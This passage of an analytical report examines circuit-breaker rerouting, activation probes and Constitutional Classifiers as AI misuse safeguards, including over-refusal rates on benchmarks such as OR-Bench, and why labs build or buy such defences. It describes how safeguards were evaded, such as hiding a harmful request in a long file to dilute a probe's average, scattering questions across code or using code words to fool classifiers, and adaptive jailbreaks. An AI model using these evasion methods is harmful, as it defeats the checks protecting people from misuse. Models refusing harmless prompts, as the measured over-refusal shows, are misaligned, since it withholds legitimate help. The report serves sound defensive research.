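| OR-Bench | 8.0 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 32.0 | 4.0 |
| XSTest | 6.8 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 43.6 | 5.2 |
| OKTest | 9.0 | 27.7 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 51.3 | 13.7 |
| PHTest | 13.7 | 52.0 | 28.7 | 4.0 | 64.3 | 8.3 |
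| ActorAttack | 58.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 71.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |

The added multi-turn conversations caused much of this over-refusal. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rerouting with single-turn data alone raised OR-Bench refusals from 1.7% to 6.7%, and adding the multi-turn data raised them to 34%. The multi-turn data also cut ActorAttack's success from 63% to 15.5%. It cannot explain the 38.5% for the 2024 model, however, because that model's inventors designed it for single-turn attacks.

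Other kinds of safety training have the same problem. When Lu and colleagues used ordinary refusal training on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, it refused 31.3% of OR-Bench, almost the same share as with circuit breakers, and ActorAttack still succeeded 52% of the time. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found less over-refusal with circuit breakers than with refusal training. Llama-3-8B refused 16.5% of harmless prompts with circuit breakers and 39.5% with refusal training, while Mistral refused 27% and 33%. These rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts and on what the judge counts as a refusal. In this test, the judge also counted indirect refusals.

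### Later versions of rerouting

Lu and colleagues designed X-Boundary to remove the over-refusal while keeping the protection. Neither of the two losses used in circuit breakers separates harmful representations from harmless ones. Lu and colleagues found that the representations of some borderline harmless prompts were mixed in with those of harmful prompts, so the model refused both.

They added a third loss. Since rerouted harmful text mostly ends up looking like a refusal inside the model, they trained the representation of a refusal, r, to sit at a right angle to the original model's representation of a borderline but harmless exchange, b:

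L_sep = ReLU(cos(r, b))

They also added harmless answers to borderline prompts to the retain set. On Llama-3-8B, OR-Bench refusals fell back to the original 8%, with no loss of protection against ActorAttack. The OR-Bench figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers drew 500 training prompts from the same collection as the benchmark, after filtering out test material. But refusals also fell steeply on XSTest and OKTest, which use handwritten prompts. On PHTest, Llama-3 still refused twice as often as it did without any defence.

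Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, went further and replaced the rerouting loss with a triplet loss, a standard way of teaching a network which items belong together:

L = ReLU(d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

Here h′ is the new representation of a harmful text, h is its old representation, p is the average of the new harmful representations, d measures distance and m is a margin. If h′ is 2 units from p and 5 units from h, and m is 4, the loss is 2 − 5 + 4 = 1. Training continues to move h′ until it is 4 units farther from h than from p. A matching loss keeps the representations of harmless text close to their original positions and away from the harmful average.

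On Llama-3-8B, this version reduced the success rate of REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger form of the GCG attack, from 13.75% with circuit breakers to zero. The model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by only about one point. But in the same tests RepBend, another 2025 successor to circuit breakers, cut the GSM8K score from 75% to 49%, a loss that would rule it out for a general-purpose assistant.

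X-Boundary, which offers a remedy for over-refusal, was published in February 2025, the same month xAI listed circuit breakers in its draft. Developers worried about over-refusal could therefore already try it when xAI removed circuit breakers in August. Over-refusal explains hesitation in 2024 better than it explains why xAI's later model cards include no rerouting method.

### Adaptive attacks

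Schwinn and Geisler reported in 2024 that embedding-space attacks succeeded against circuit breakers 100% of the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reported 100% success against circuit breakers on HarmBench and above 90% against most of the 12 defences it tested. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) found that 54.2% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against Llama-3 with circuit breakers, compared with the 3.8% average that the technique's inventors had reported for single-turn attacks.

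The embedding attack requires the model's weights, which users of most commercial products do not have because the models are hosted. It is therefore mainly a concern for developers who release their weights. The attacks by Nasr's and Bullwinkel's teams used ordinary text, so those results do apply to hosted models.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge. Simko and colleagues scored one set of embedding attacks on the rerouted Llama-3 with two automatic judges, and the success rate was 90.2% with HarmBench's judge and 29.3% with StrongREJECT's. They found that HarmBench's judge tended to score an answer by its opening words, even if the rest was nonsense, and rerouted models often start well and then stutter. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which makes their 100% success rate harder to dismiss.

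The study is especially relevant here because it shows that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind knew circuit breakers well enough to break them. But it came out in October 2025, two months after xAI had dropped the technique, so it cannot have prompted that decision. It also grouped circuit breakers with defences that train on known attacks, which is a poor fit because rerouting does not train on attacks.

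Defences that companies have deployed also fail. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Google's Model Armor and Meta's PromptGuard, two filters meant to catch malicious prompts. Those tests involved prompt injection, so the rates are not directly comparable with the one for circuit breakers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in June that Anthropic had classed a jailbreak of its Claude Mythos model as potentially narrow and still maintained that nobody had found a universal one. If labs accept filters that can be broken, imperfect robustness alone cannot explain why they would reject circuit breakers.

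A lab choosing between defences that a determined attacker can beat will compare their other qualities. Nasr and colleagues still considered filters useful as one layer of protection, because they are relatively easy to deploy, require no change to the model and block unsophisticated attacks.

The inventors never claimed their models were unbreakable. Hendrycks, posting on a forum as Dan H, wrote that the team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week of trying, and that people known for jailbreaking had found the model very hard to break. He wrote that it would already be a "tremendous advance" if a model resisted jailbreaks for more than a day. An outside jailbreaker later reported breaking Cygnet, the team's strongest model, in three hours.

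The two sides of this exchange disagree about what a defence is for. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to beat. That difficulty matters a great deal to a company that can watch its traffic and close suspicious accounts, because an attack that needs thousands of attempts is much easier to catch than one that works the first time. None of the three re-evaluations establishes how much more effort an attacker would need to beat rerouting in that setting.

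Some evidence also suggests that defences based on representations can withstand adaptive attacks better than the first versions did. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an attack that consistently defeated JBShield, which checks the model's representations for signs of a jailbreak. The researchers then built a replacement that compares representations across several layers. Attackers with full knowledge of the replacement succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. However, it is a detector, so it is closer to a probe than to rerouting, and it still had trouble with attacks written in natural language.

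### Further training

Developers keep training models after release, and some let customers fine-tune them on their own data. This further training can gradually remove a safeguard stored in the weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons in language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They measured this knowledge with harmless stand-in questions. When they trained the models further on unrelated text from Wikipedia, the circuit breakers quickly stopped working. Other models had never learned the material because the researchers had filtered it out of their original training data, and these models did not acquire it when trained on the same Wikipedia text.

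Retraining can remove the protection, which is a serious weakness for an open-weight model because anyone can download and retrain it. On a hosted model, the developer can apply rerouting as the last step and repeat it after each update. Customer fine-tuning is harder to handle, because the developer would have to apply rerouting to every customized copy or check that the protection had survived. A separate filter avoids this problem because retraining the model does not change the filter.

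Fine-tuning also wears away ordinary refusal training, which labs still use. O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breakers for the comparison because earlier work had found that they resisted this kind of tampering better than the other available methods. The models they tested were text predictors without chat training, so circuit breakers may fail at a different speed in a finished assistant.

In another experiment from the same study, the researchers gave models a passage containing the answer to a dangerous question and then asked the question. Models trained on filtered data could answer from the passage, but models that also had circuit breakers largely failed to. This protection would be valuable for an agent with web search, which can look up information missing from its training data. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

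### Large models, reasoning and agents

The largest model in any of these tests of rerouting was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, tested by Lu and colleagues. Circuit breakers protected it about as well as they protected smaller models, and its scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed. This is mildly encouraging, but frontier models are far larger.

Reasoning models are a bigger worry because they write out a long chain of thought before answering, and the chain can contain harmful material even if the answer does not. Lu and colleagues tried circuit breakers on two small models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. On the Llama-based one, circuit breakers only reduced the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded from 55.4% to 52.8%, while X-Boundary reduced it to 13.3%.

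The researchers suggested that reasoning models may represent text differently from ordinary ones, though poor settings could also explain the result. Refusals of harmless prompts also barely rose, from 1% to 3.7% on OR-Bench, so the training seems to have had little effect overall. X-Boundary's success on the same model shows that training on representations can work for reasoning models, at least small ones. No published result showed whether it worked on a model many times larger, so a developer in 2025 would still have had to test that.

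The computing required is a weaker objection. Simko and colleagues warned that the most demanding version of their method, which takes up to 12 hours on one H200 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model, might not scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. If computing time grew in proportion to model size, a model 100 times larger would need about 1,200 chip-hours, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models. The original rerouting method needed far less computing than this version. The larger burden would be the engineers' time spent finding settings that work and retesting the whole model.

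The inventors' agent test covered only direct requests to a small model. A product agent may take hundreds of steps, and a false alarm can do more damage there than in a chat. Simko and colleagues cautioned that models defended in this way may become incoherent when they mistake a harmless input for a harmful one, with harmful consequences in critical settings. An agent that becomes incoherent halfway through moving a company's files could leave them disorganized, unless the developer also builds a monitor to catch the failure and stop the task cleanly.

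### Changes of policy

The last requirement is fast updates. None of these studies timed an update, so the argument that rerouting fails this requirement is based on its design. Developers' views of risk can change within months, as xAI's view of cyberattacks did between December 2025 and June 2026.

When a new category of harm emerges, a company that relies on a filter can retrain or reconfigure the filter alone. With rerouting, it has to write harmful and harmless examples for the new category, retrain the main model, and repeat its evaluations, because changing the weights can affect anything the model does. The earlier training may not cover the new harm, since rerouting protects best against harms similar to those in its training data.

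The strictness of a circuit breaker is also harder to adjust. A filter or probe produces a score, so an operator who sees too many false alarms can quickly raise the threshold. Rerouting has no threshold to adjust after training. A single rerouted model also cannot easily treat a vetted virologist differently from an anonymous user. A developer could get around this by keeping the adapter separate from the main weights and loading it only for some customers, but this would make the system more complicated.

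These practical differences would matter less if rerouting worked much better than the alternatives. One researcher had expected probes to match it, but reran the comparison with the released code and conceded that rerouting had beaten simple linear probes. The researcher still expected probes to perform equally well if someone put as much effort into them, and preferred classifiers because they seemed easier to control. Hendrycks wrote that a detector with similar performance would be fine and that developers might combine one with rerouting.

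A developer could combine circuit breakers with filters, using circuit breakers for content that a model should never produce for anyone, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Rules about that content rarely change, so slow updates would do little harm. The developer would still need filters for everything else. Once those were running, circuit breakers would have to stop enough additional attacks to justify retraining and retesting the company's main product.

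## The view that labs take outside ideas and rebuild them

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built monitors that check a model's activations for signs of misuse. Each published a detailed account of its design in January 2026. Neither design includes rerouting, but both rely on the observation behind circuit breakers, that harmful requests and answers put a model into recognisable internal states.

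Outside research may therefore reach products as ideas more often than as finished techniques. Engineers at a lab read the papers, keep a principle that looks useful and redesign the rest around their own models and traffic. They may also have commercial reasons for doing the work themselves. If labs do rework ideas this way, a search for circuit breakers by name will miss much of the influence of outside work. The two companies' papers credit outsiders for parts of their designs, but mostly for research on probes and only slightly for circuit breakers.

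### From diagnostic tool to safeguard

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information a neural network holds at each layer. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. If the classifier could tell cats from dogs at some layer, for example, that layer must already separate the two in a way that a simple classifier can detect.

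In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues write that later researchers turned probes from a diagnostic tool into a safety monitor, citing *Representation Engineering* (2023). Zou and colleagues tested their harmfulness probes in 2024. In 2025, Alex McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect high-stakes conversations, another group used them to detect deception, and an Anthropic team studied them as a way to make its classifiers cheaper to run.

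Kramár and colleagues cite the circuit-breaker paper as an example of one probe type, a small neural network that reads activations. They also list it, alongside Alain and Bengio, among earlier work on linear probes. The citations show that Google's researchers knew the paper, but don't prove that they based their probes on it, since researchers often cite a paper as a convenient example of something they learned elsewhere.

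### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which can closely resemble requests for help with ordinary security work. Checking every prompt with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of the service. A probe costs far less because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed.

For a prompt S with n tokens, let x_j be the activations of token j at a layer halfway through the model. The simplest probe multiplies them by a list of learned weights, w, and averages the results:

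f(S) = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

The system adds a constant and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can step in before the model answers. The researchers trained their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts.

Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten tokens of a harmful request score 8 each, every harmless token scores −0.5, and the probe flags any average above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (80 − 45)/100, or 0.35, and the probe catches the request. If an attacker puts the same request in a file of 10,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.49 and the probe misses it. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker has plenty of room to hide a request in harmless code.

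An attention probe tries to fix this by learning which tokens deserve more weight, but a very long text can still swamp the few that matter. The researchers' MultiMax design takes the highest-scoring token instead of an average. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, giving y_j, and then scores it with several sets of learned weights, v_h, called heads:

f(S) = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

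In the invented example, the highest score is 8 however long the file is. But a longer text also gives harmless tokens more chances to score high by accident. As a compromise, the probe that the researchers selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so one stray token has less effect.

The table shows error rates as percentages. The overall error is a weighted average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks.

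| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Selected probe (windows) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
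| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 13.4 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The selected probe performed almost as well without those extra resources.

The researchers estimate that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model classifier. Which is more accurate depends on how the errors are weighted. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better overall in the table, but when the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight used there, the selected probe had an error of 0.88% and Flash 1.32%. The margins of uncertainty are also wide.

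They then combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, it treats the prompt as an attack.
- If the score falls between them, a language model decides.

A cascade of the selected probe and Flash made fewer errors than either alone, at roughly one-fiftieth the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The paper gives the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Either way, few prompts need Flash, because most are clearly harmless or clearly harmful.

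Kramár and colleagues write that these findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini, and they thank the Google team that added them. This is good evidence that Gemini uses probes against cyber misuse, but not that it uses the selected probe or this particular cascade, because the researchers do not say which version of either Google deployed.

They also admit that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Flash missed. Google therefore cannot have chosen probes for their robustness to adaptive attackers. In the paper, the advantage of probes is that they catch many ordinary attacks using almost no compute.

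### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic started instead with separate filters and arrived at a similar design. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content in plain language. A language model generated examples from these rules, and the researchers used the examples to train one classifier that reads prompts and another that reads answers as they appear. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

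*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two ways around this system. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across a long piece of code and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It made the system harder to break but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they added a smaller classifier that screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to the larger one. The smaller classifier can be oversensitive because an exchange it flags wrongly just gets a second check.

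Cunningham and colleagues next tried a linear probe as the low-compute first stage. Zou and colleagues had used activations from a single layer and stopped the answer if any token scored too high. Cunningham's group used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm by itself.

They also changed the training loss. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the text as it appears. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate for that paragraph, since the label is "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other. The new loss gives each position t a weight based on its smoothed score, z_t:

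L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z_t)), where w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

BCE is the standard penalty for a wrong yes-or-no prediction, y is the label, and σ converts a score into a probability. If the scores at two positions are −2 and 3, their weights are about 0.7% and 99.3%. The loss therefore adds almost no penalty when the probe scores the harmless opening as harmless, but it penalizes a confident false alarm heavily.

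The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, because otherwise a classifier could look more robust just by blocking more. At that setting, the probe let through about 1.4% of some 7,000 attempts by human testers to get information about weapons. It did nearly as well as the larger of the two separate classifiers. Combining the two worked better still because they tended to make different mistakes, though the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

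In the final system, the probe screens every exchange, and the larger classifier checks the ones the probe flags. The decision on a flagged exchange combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The table compares the four systems. A "serious jailbreak" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Test queries | Refusals on production traffic |
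|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to explain. The gain in robustness is less certain, because testers found only one jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At the two-classifier system's rate they would have found one or two, so the results don't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break. In over 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a universal jailbreak (one that works across the test questions) for the probe system. The two-classifier system also survived its bounty programme, but experts working outside the programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

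Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two-classifier system without a probe had an even lower refusal rate.

### What a cascade costs per thousand requests

The paper's figures are enough to work out where the savings come from. Suppose one check by the larger classifier takes one unit of compute and all exchanges are equally long. The smaller classifier takes about a third of a unit and passes on about 10% of traffic. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5%.

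| Design | Screening 1,000 exchanges | Second check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger classifier checks everything | none | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Smaller classifier, then larger | 1,000 × ⅓ ≈ 333 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 433 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | about 0 | 55 × 1 = 55 | 55 |

In the middle row, screening uses 77% of the compute, so improving the second stage would save little. The probe nearly eliminates the compute used for screening and cuts the total about eightfold, which matches the researchers' own figure. Their overall 40-fold reduction from the original exchange classifier also includes gains from newer models and more efficient software.

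Out of every 2,000 exchanges, the system would give 110 a second check and block only one, a refusal rate of 0.05%. The compute it uses now depends almost entirely on how often the probe triggers that check. If a new kind of traffic made the probe flag 20% of exchanges, the total would rise from 55 units to 200.

### Which parts Anthropic deployed

Anthropic has clearly used Constitutional Classifiers in its products. It deployed the first version in 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections, which are stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The refusal rates for the exchange classifier and the two-classifier system also come from production traffic.

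It is less clear whether the full system with a probe is in production. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 in what they call a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real requests without acting on the results. Anthropic described the same month simply as "deployment". In its abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the two-classifier version as the production system and describes probes as something the team explored.

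Later reports suggest live use. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that Anthropic had rolled out its upgraded filtering system earlier in 2026. The best evidence for probes in particular comes from the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic announced new probes for detecting cyber misuse. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic was deploying them. At that point the probes only detected misuse, and the company said that it "may" start blocking traffic in real time. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes as the basis for monitoring cyber misuse of that model.

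Probes are therefore deployed on both Gemini and Claude. For Claude, the public evidence is stronger for probes that detect cyber misuse than for the exact combination of probe and classifier in the January paper.

### Reading representations or altering them

Neither lab's paper tests rerouting against probes. Cunningham and colleagues mention the circuit-breaker method only as related work. Both teams argue for probes by comparing them with more expensive language-model classifiers. Their reasons for preferring probes to rerouting, if they ever compared the two, can therefore only be inferred.

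| | Rerouting | Probing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | Training changes them | Unchanged | Documented in both designs |
| Strictness | Retrain with other data or settings | Move the threshold | Documented for probes; inferred for rerouting |
| Updates | Retrain and retest the main model | Retrain the probe alone | Inferred, since nobody has published timings |
| Records | A broken answer, with no score | A score for each exchange | Scores documented; their value in choosing a method inferred |

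The first difference probably matters most to a company with a finished model, because an engineer can switch off a faulty probe and get the original model back.

Anthropic's recent models show how much a developer may want to adjust a safeguard after launch. Anthropic gave the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model released in 2026, a wider "safety margin" than those on earlier models, so they block more requests that are probably harmless. It later reported fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch. When a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). These cases concern Anthropic's classifiers in general, so they support the argument for probes only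 by analogy.

A score also lets the developer choose what happens next, whereas a circuit breaker can only disrupt the model's answer. Anthropic passes flagged cyber requests from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing them. The probes on Opus 4.6 help staff track misuse and decide how to respond.

Probes also take work to maintain. Each one is trained to read a particular model, so a developer would normally have to train a new one for each release, whereas a separate filter can protect several models.

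### How outside ideas reach a lab

Ideas that reach labs through publication are the easiest to trace. Kramár and colleagues credit the attention probe to a 2025 paper by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, the multi-head version to researchers writing for the nonprofit EleutherAI, and the use of sliding windows to McKenzie and colleagues. They took another baseline from Anthropic, so labs also take ideas from competitors. Cunningham and colleagues say their training loss is closely related to McKenzie's probes and explain how it differs.

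Anthropic has since rebuilt another idea that outsiders had worked on. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, in use since June 2026, that asks Claude to assess each conversation right after it responds. The paper cites earlier work on models that monitor themselves, including a blog post from Redwood Research, an outside safety group. Because Claude has already processed the conversation, the check requires only a short instruction and a brief answer. On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is one of the clearest cases of rebuilding because Anthropic names its sources and confirms that the system is in use.

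Researchers also carry ideas between groups. Joshua Engels co-wrote the 2025 paper that introduced attention probes, then ran Google DeepMind's automated search for better probes, which started from that design. This is the closest documented case to a lab hiring someone to bring in a technique, although the author lists do not show whether Google recruited Engels for this work. Neel Nanda also worked on both the 2025 paper and the Google paper, so the two groups overlapped from the start.

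The first *Constitutional Classifiers* paper is an example of joint work. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote it with co-authors from Haize Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems. The author list shows that outsiders contributed to research that later became a product, but not which ideas were theirs.

A lab can use released code and data to check its own work. Kramár and colleagues at Google tested their probes on public datasets from Kantamneni's team, using the same open model, Google's Gemma 2. Their best probes separated the categories more accurately than the earlier team's baseline. This was a side experiment, and there is no sign that any of the code went into Gemini.

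Fellowships are the hardest route to trace to a product. Schmidt Sciences funds Dan Hendrycks's work on representation engineering, and both labs cite the 2023 paper he co-wrote on it. But no public source links the fellowship to the probes in either lab's models.

### Whether labs would have got there anyway

Labs might have reached these designs without help from recent outside research. Probes had existed for eight years when the circuit-breaker paper appeared, and Kramár and colleagues trace cascades back further, to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images. Any company with millions of users and a classifier that takes a lot of compute has an obvious reason to run a lighter check first. Sharma and colleagues had already noted in early 2025 that their training data could be used for linear probes, citing Alain and Bengio. Anthropic describes its probes as building on its own interpretability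 research, which studies how models work internally.

Google's automated search also supports this objection. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and rediscovered MultiMax. If a program can find the design by trial and error, Google's engineers had little need for an outsider to suggest it. However, the search started from an attention probe, so it shows that the last step was easy but not that Google could have skipped the earlier ones.

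The objection is weaker for specific features such as attention probes and sliding windows, which the labs explicitly credit to published papers. Without those papers, the labs might have found something just as good, but perhaps later or with more work. The objection is much stronger for circuit breakers, because Google cites the 2024 paper for types of probe that had other sources, and Anthropic cites it for a method the company did not use. Both companies could probably have built the same monitors if nobody had invented rerouting.

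## The view that labs keep core safeguards in house

Zico Kolter, a co-author of the circuit-breaker paper, also co-founded Gray Swan, runs Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and sits on OpenAI's board. In a public conversation in February 2025, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked him whether the big AI companies would want to develop techniques like Gray Swan's themselves instead of trusting a third party. Kolter largely agreed. "The AI labs are not the market for our adversarial robustness product," he said in the transcript, *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025). He added that labs did buy Gray Swan's testing tools.

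Kolter gave two reasons. First, he said, labs regard the reliability and safety they build into their models as a "core technology" and part of their business plan, so they will want to do that work in house. Second, other businesses mean different things by "safe". For instance, a company may not want its customer-service chatbot to write code, although writing code is harmless and most users of a general assistant would expect it. Kolter doubted that the labs wanted to tailor their models to many such customers, which left that work to companies like his.

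He was explaining his company's strategy and predicting what labs would want, and he gave no example of a lab that had considered and rejected Gray Swan's defence. But his seat on OpenAI's board gives him a closer view of a lab's thinking than most founders have. He still held the seat in June 2026, when the podcast Latent Space introduced him as a member of the board's Safety and Security Committee.

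His remark was also about sales, and xAI could have used the published method without becoming a customer. The transcript is dated February 9, 2025, one day before xAI's draft framework listed circuit breakers as a possible safeguard.

Labs have said little in public about why they build safeguards instead of buying them. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each described their probes in detail, but neither compared an in-house team with an outside supplier. The rest of the case for this view comes from economics and the practical demands of the work.

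### Selling an idea that the buyer has to see

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that information is hard to sell because buyers do not know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for free. A strong property right would solve the problem by letting the seller reveal the idea and still charge for its use. But Arrow thought the law could only partly protect something so intangible, because using an idea in a product reveals at least some of it, and employees take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

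Zou and colleagues removed this difficulty for rerouting in 2024 by publishing the loss functions and settings and releasing their code on GitHub. Any lab could then test the method on its own models without paying Gray Swan or telling it. A lab would need to check the code's licence before using the code in a product. Engineers could also write their own version from the paper's equations, unless a patent covered the method.

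Gray Swan could still sell what the paper leaves out, such as fresh attack data, later improvements, or experience of which settings work. Arrow's problem applies to all of these. He suggested that a buyer who cannot judge a piece of information might go by the average value of similar information in the past. Sellers of jailbreak defences would do badly under that rule, because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested. Suppose one in ten unpublished defences were worth $20 million to a lab and the rest were worth nothing. A lab that could not tell them apart would pay at most $2 million for any of them, and the supplier of the good one might well refuse to sell at that price.

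Safeguards are easier to sell than most ideas in one respect, because a buyer can test a defence without seeing how it works. A supplier can let a lab's red team attack a protected model through a chat window, much as outsiders attacked Cygnet. It can also agree to pay a penalty if anyone breaks the defence within a set time, which would be costly for a supplier with a weak product. But both only cover the defence on the supplier's demonstration model, and the lab needs to know how the defence would work on its own model. To find out, either the lab has to give the supplier access to its model, or the supplier has to show the lab its method.

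Arrow also thought that large companies had an advantage in research. Research often fails, and insuring an inventor against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. A large corporation can in effect insure itself by running many projects, each small compared with its revenue. A frontier developer can try filters, probes and several kinds of safety training at once and drop the ones that don't work, while a start-up that depends on a single defence may not survive if that defence fails.

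### Specialised work and dependence on a supplier

Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, argued that buying a standard product is normally cheaper than making it if dealing with a supplier costs almost nothing. A supplier with many customers can work on a larger scale and balance one customer's busy periods against another's quiet ones. The buyer also avoids the bureaucracy of running another department.

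This changes when the work requires investments useful to only one customer. If a supplier builds equipment or trains staff for a particular buyer, it cannot easily use them for anyone else, and the buyer cannot easily find an equally good supplier. Even if many companies competed for the original contract, the two sides then depend on each other. No contract can anticipate everything, so each unexpected change leads to more bargaining, in which both sides have a reason to hold out for a bigger share. Williamson argued that companies tend to bring such work in house, especially when they need it often enough to justify a permanent team.

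To fit rerouting to a frontier model, engineers would have to choose the layers, write examples that match the lab's own rules, balance the two losses, and check the results against the lab's internal tests. Much of this work would be useless to another developer.

The necessary skill can also be hard to pass on. Williamson cites the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who described a Hungarian factory that imported a new machine for blowing light bulbs. The factory failed for a year to produce one flawless bulb, though an identical machine was working well in Germany. Released code can cause similar trouble, and poor settings may explain why circuit breakers did so little for one of Lu and colleagues' reasoning models. A specialist could sell a lab the missing know-how, but the lab would need the specialist less once its own staff had learned it.

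Williamson's theory leads to different predictions for different kinds of safety work:

| Work | Specialised to one developer? | How often a developer needs it | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text filter | Slightly | Constantly | Buy |
| Set of test questions on a technical subject | Partly | Occasionally | Hire outside experts |
| Rerouting for a frontier model | Highly | Every major release | Do it in house |
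| Probes for a frontier model | Highly | Every major release | Do it in house |

The public record fits most of these predictions. xAI worked with SecureBio on its biology and chemistry questions, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic built their own probes. The first row fits badly, because Anthropic and xAI both built their own text filters, even though a text filter is the closest thing to a standard part. It works without access to the model's internals, and a developer can replace one filter with another. Either these filters are more specialised than they look, because each enforces one company's rules, or the labs have reasons that the theory does not cover.

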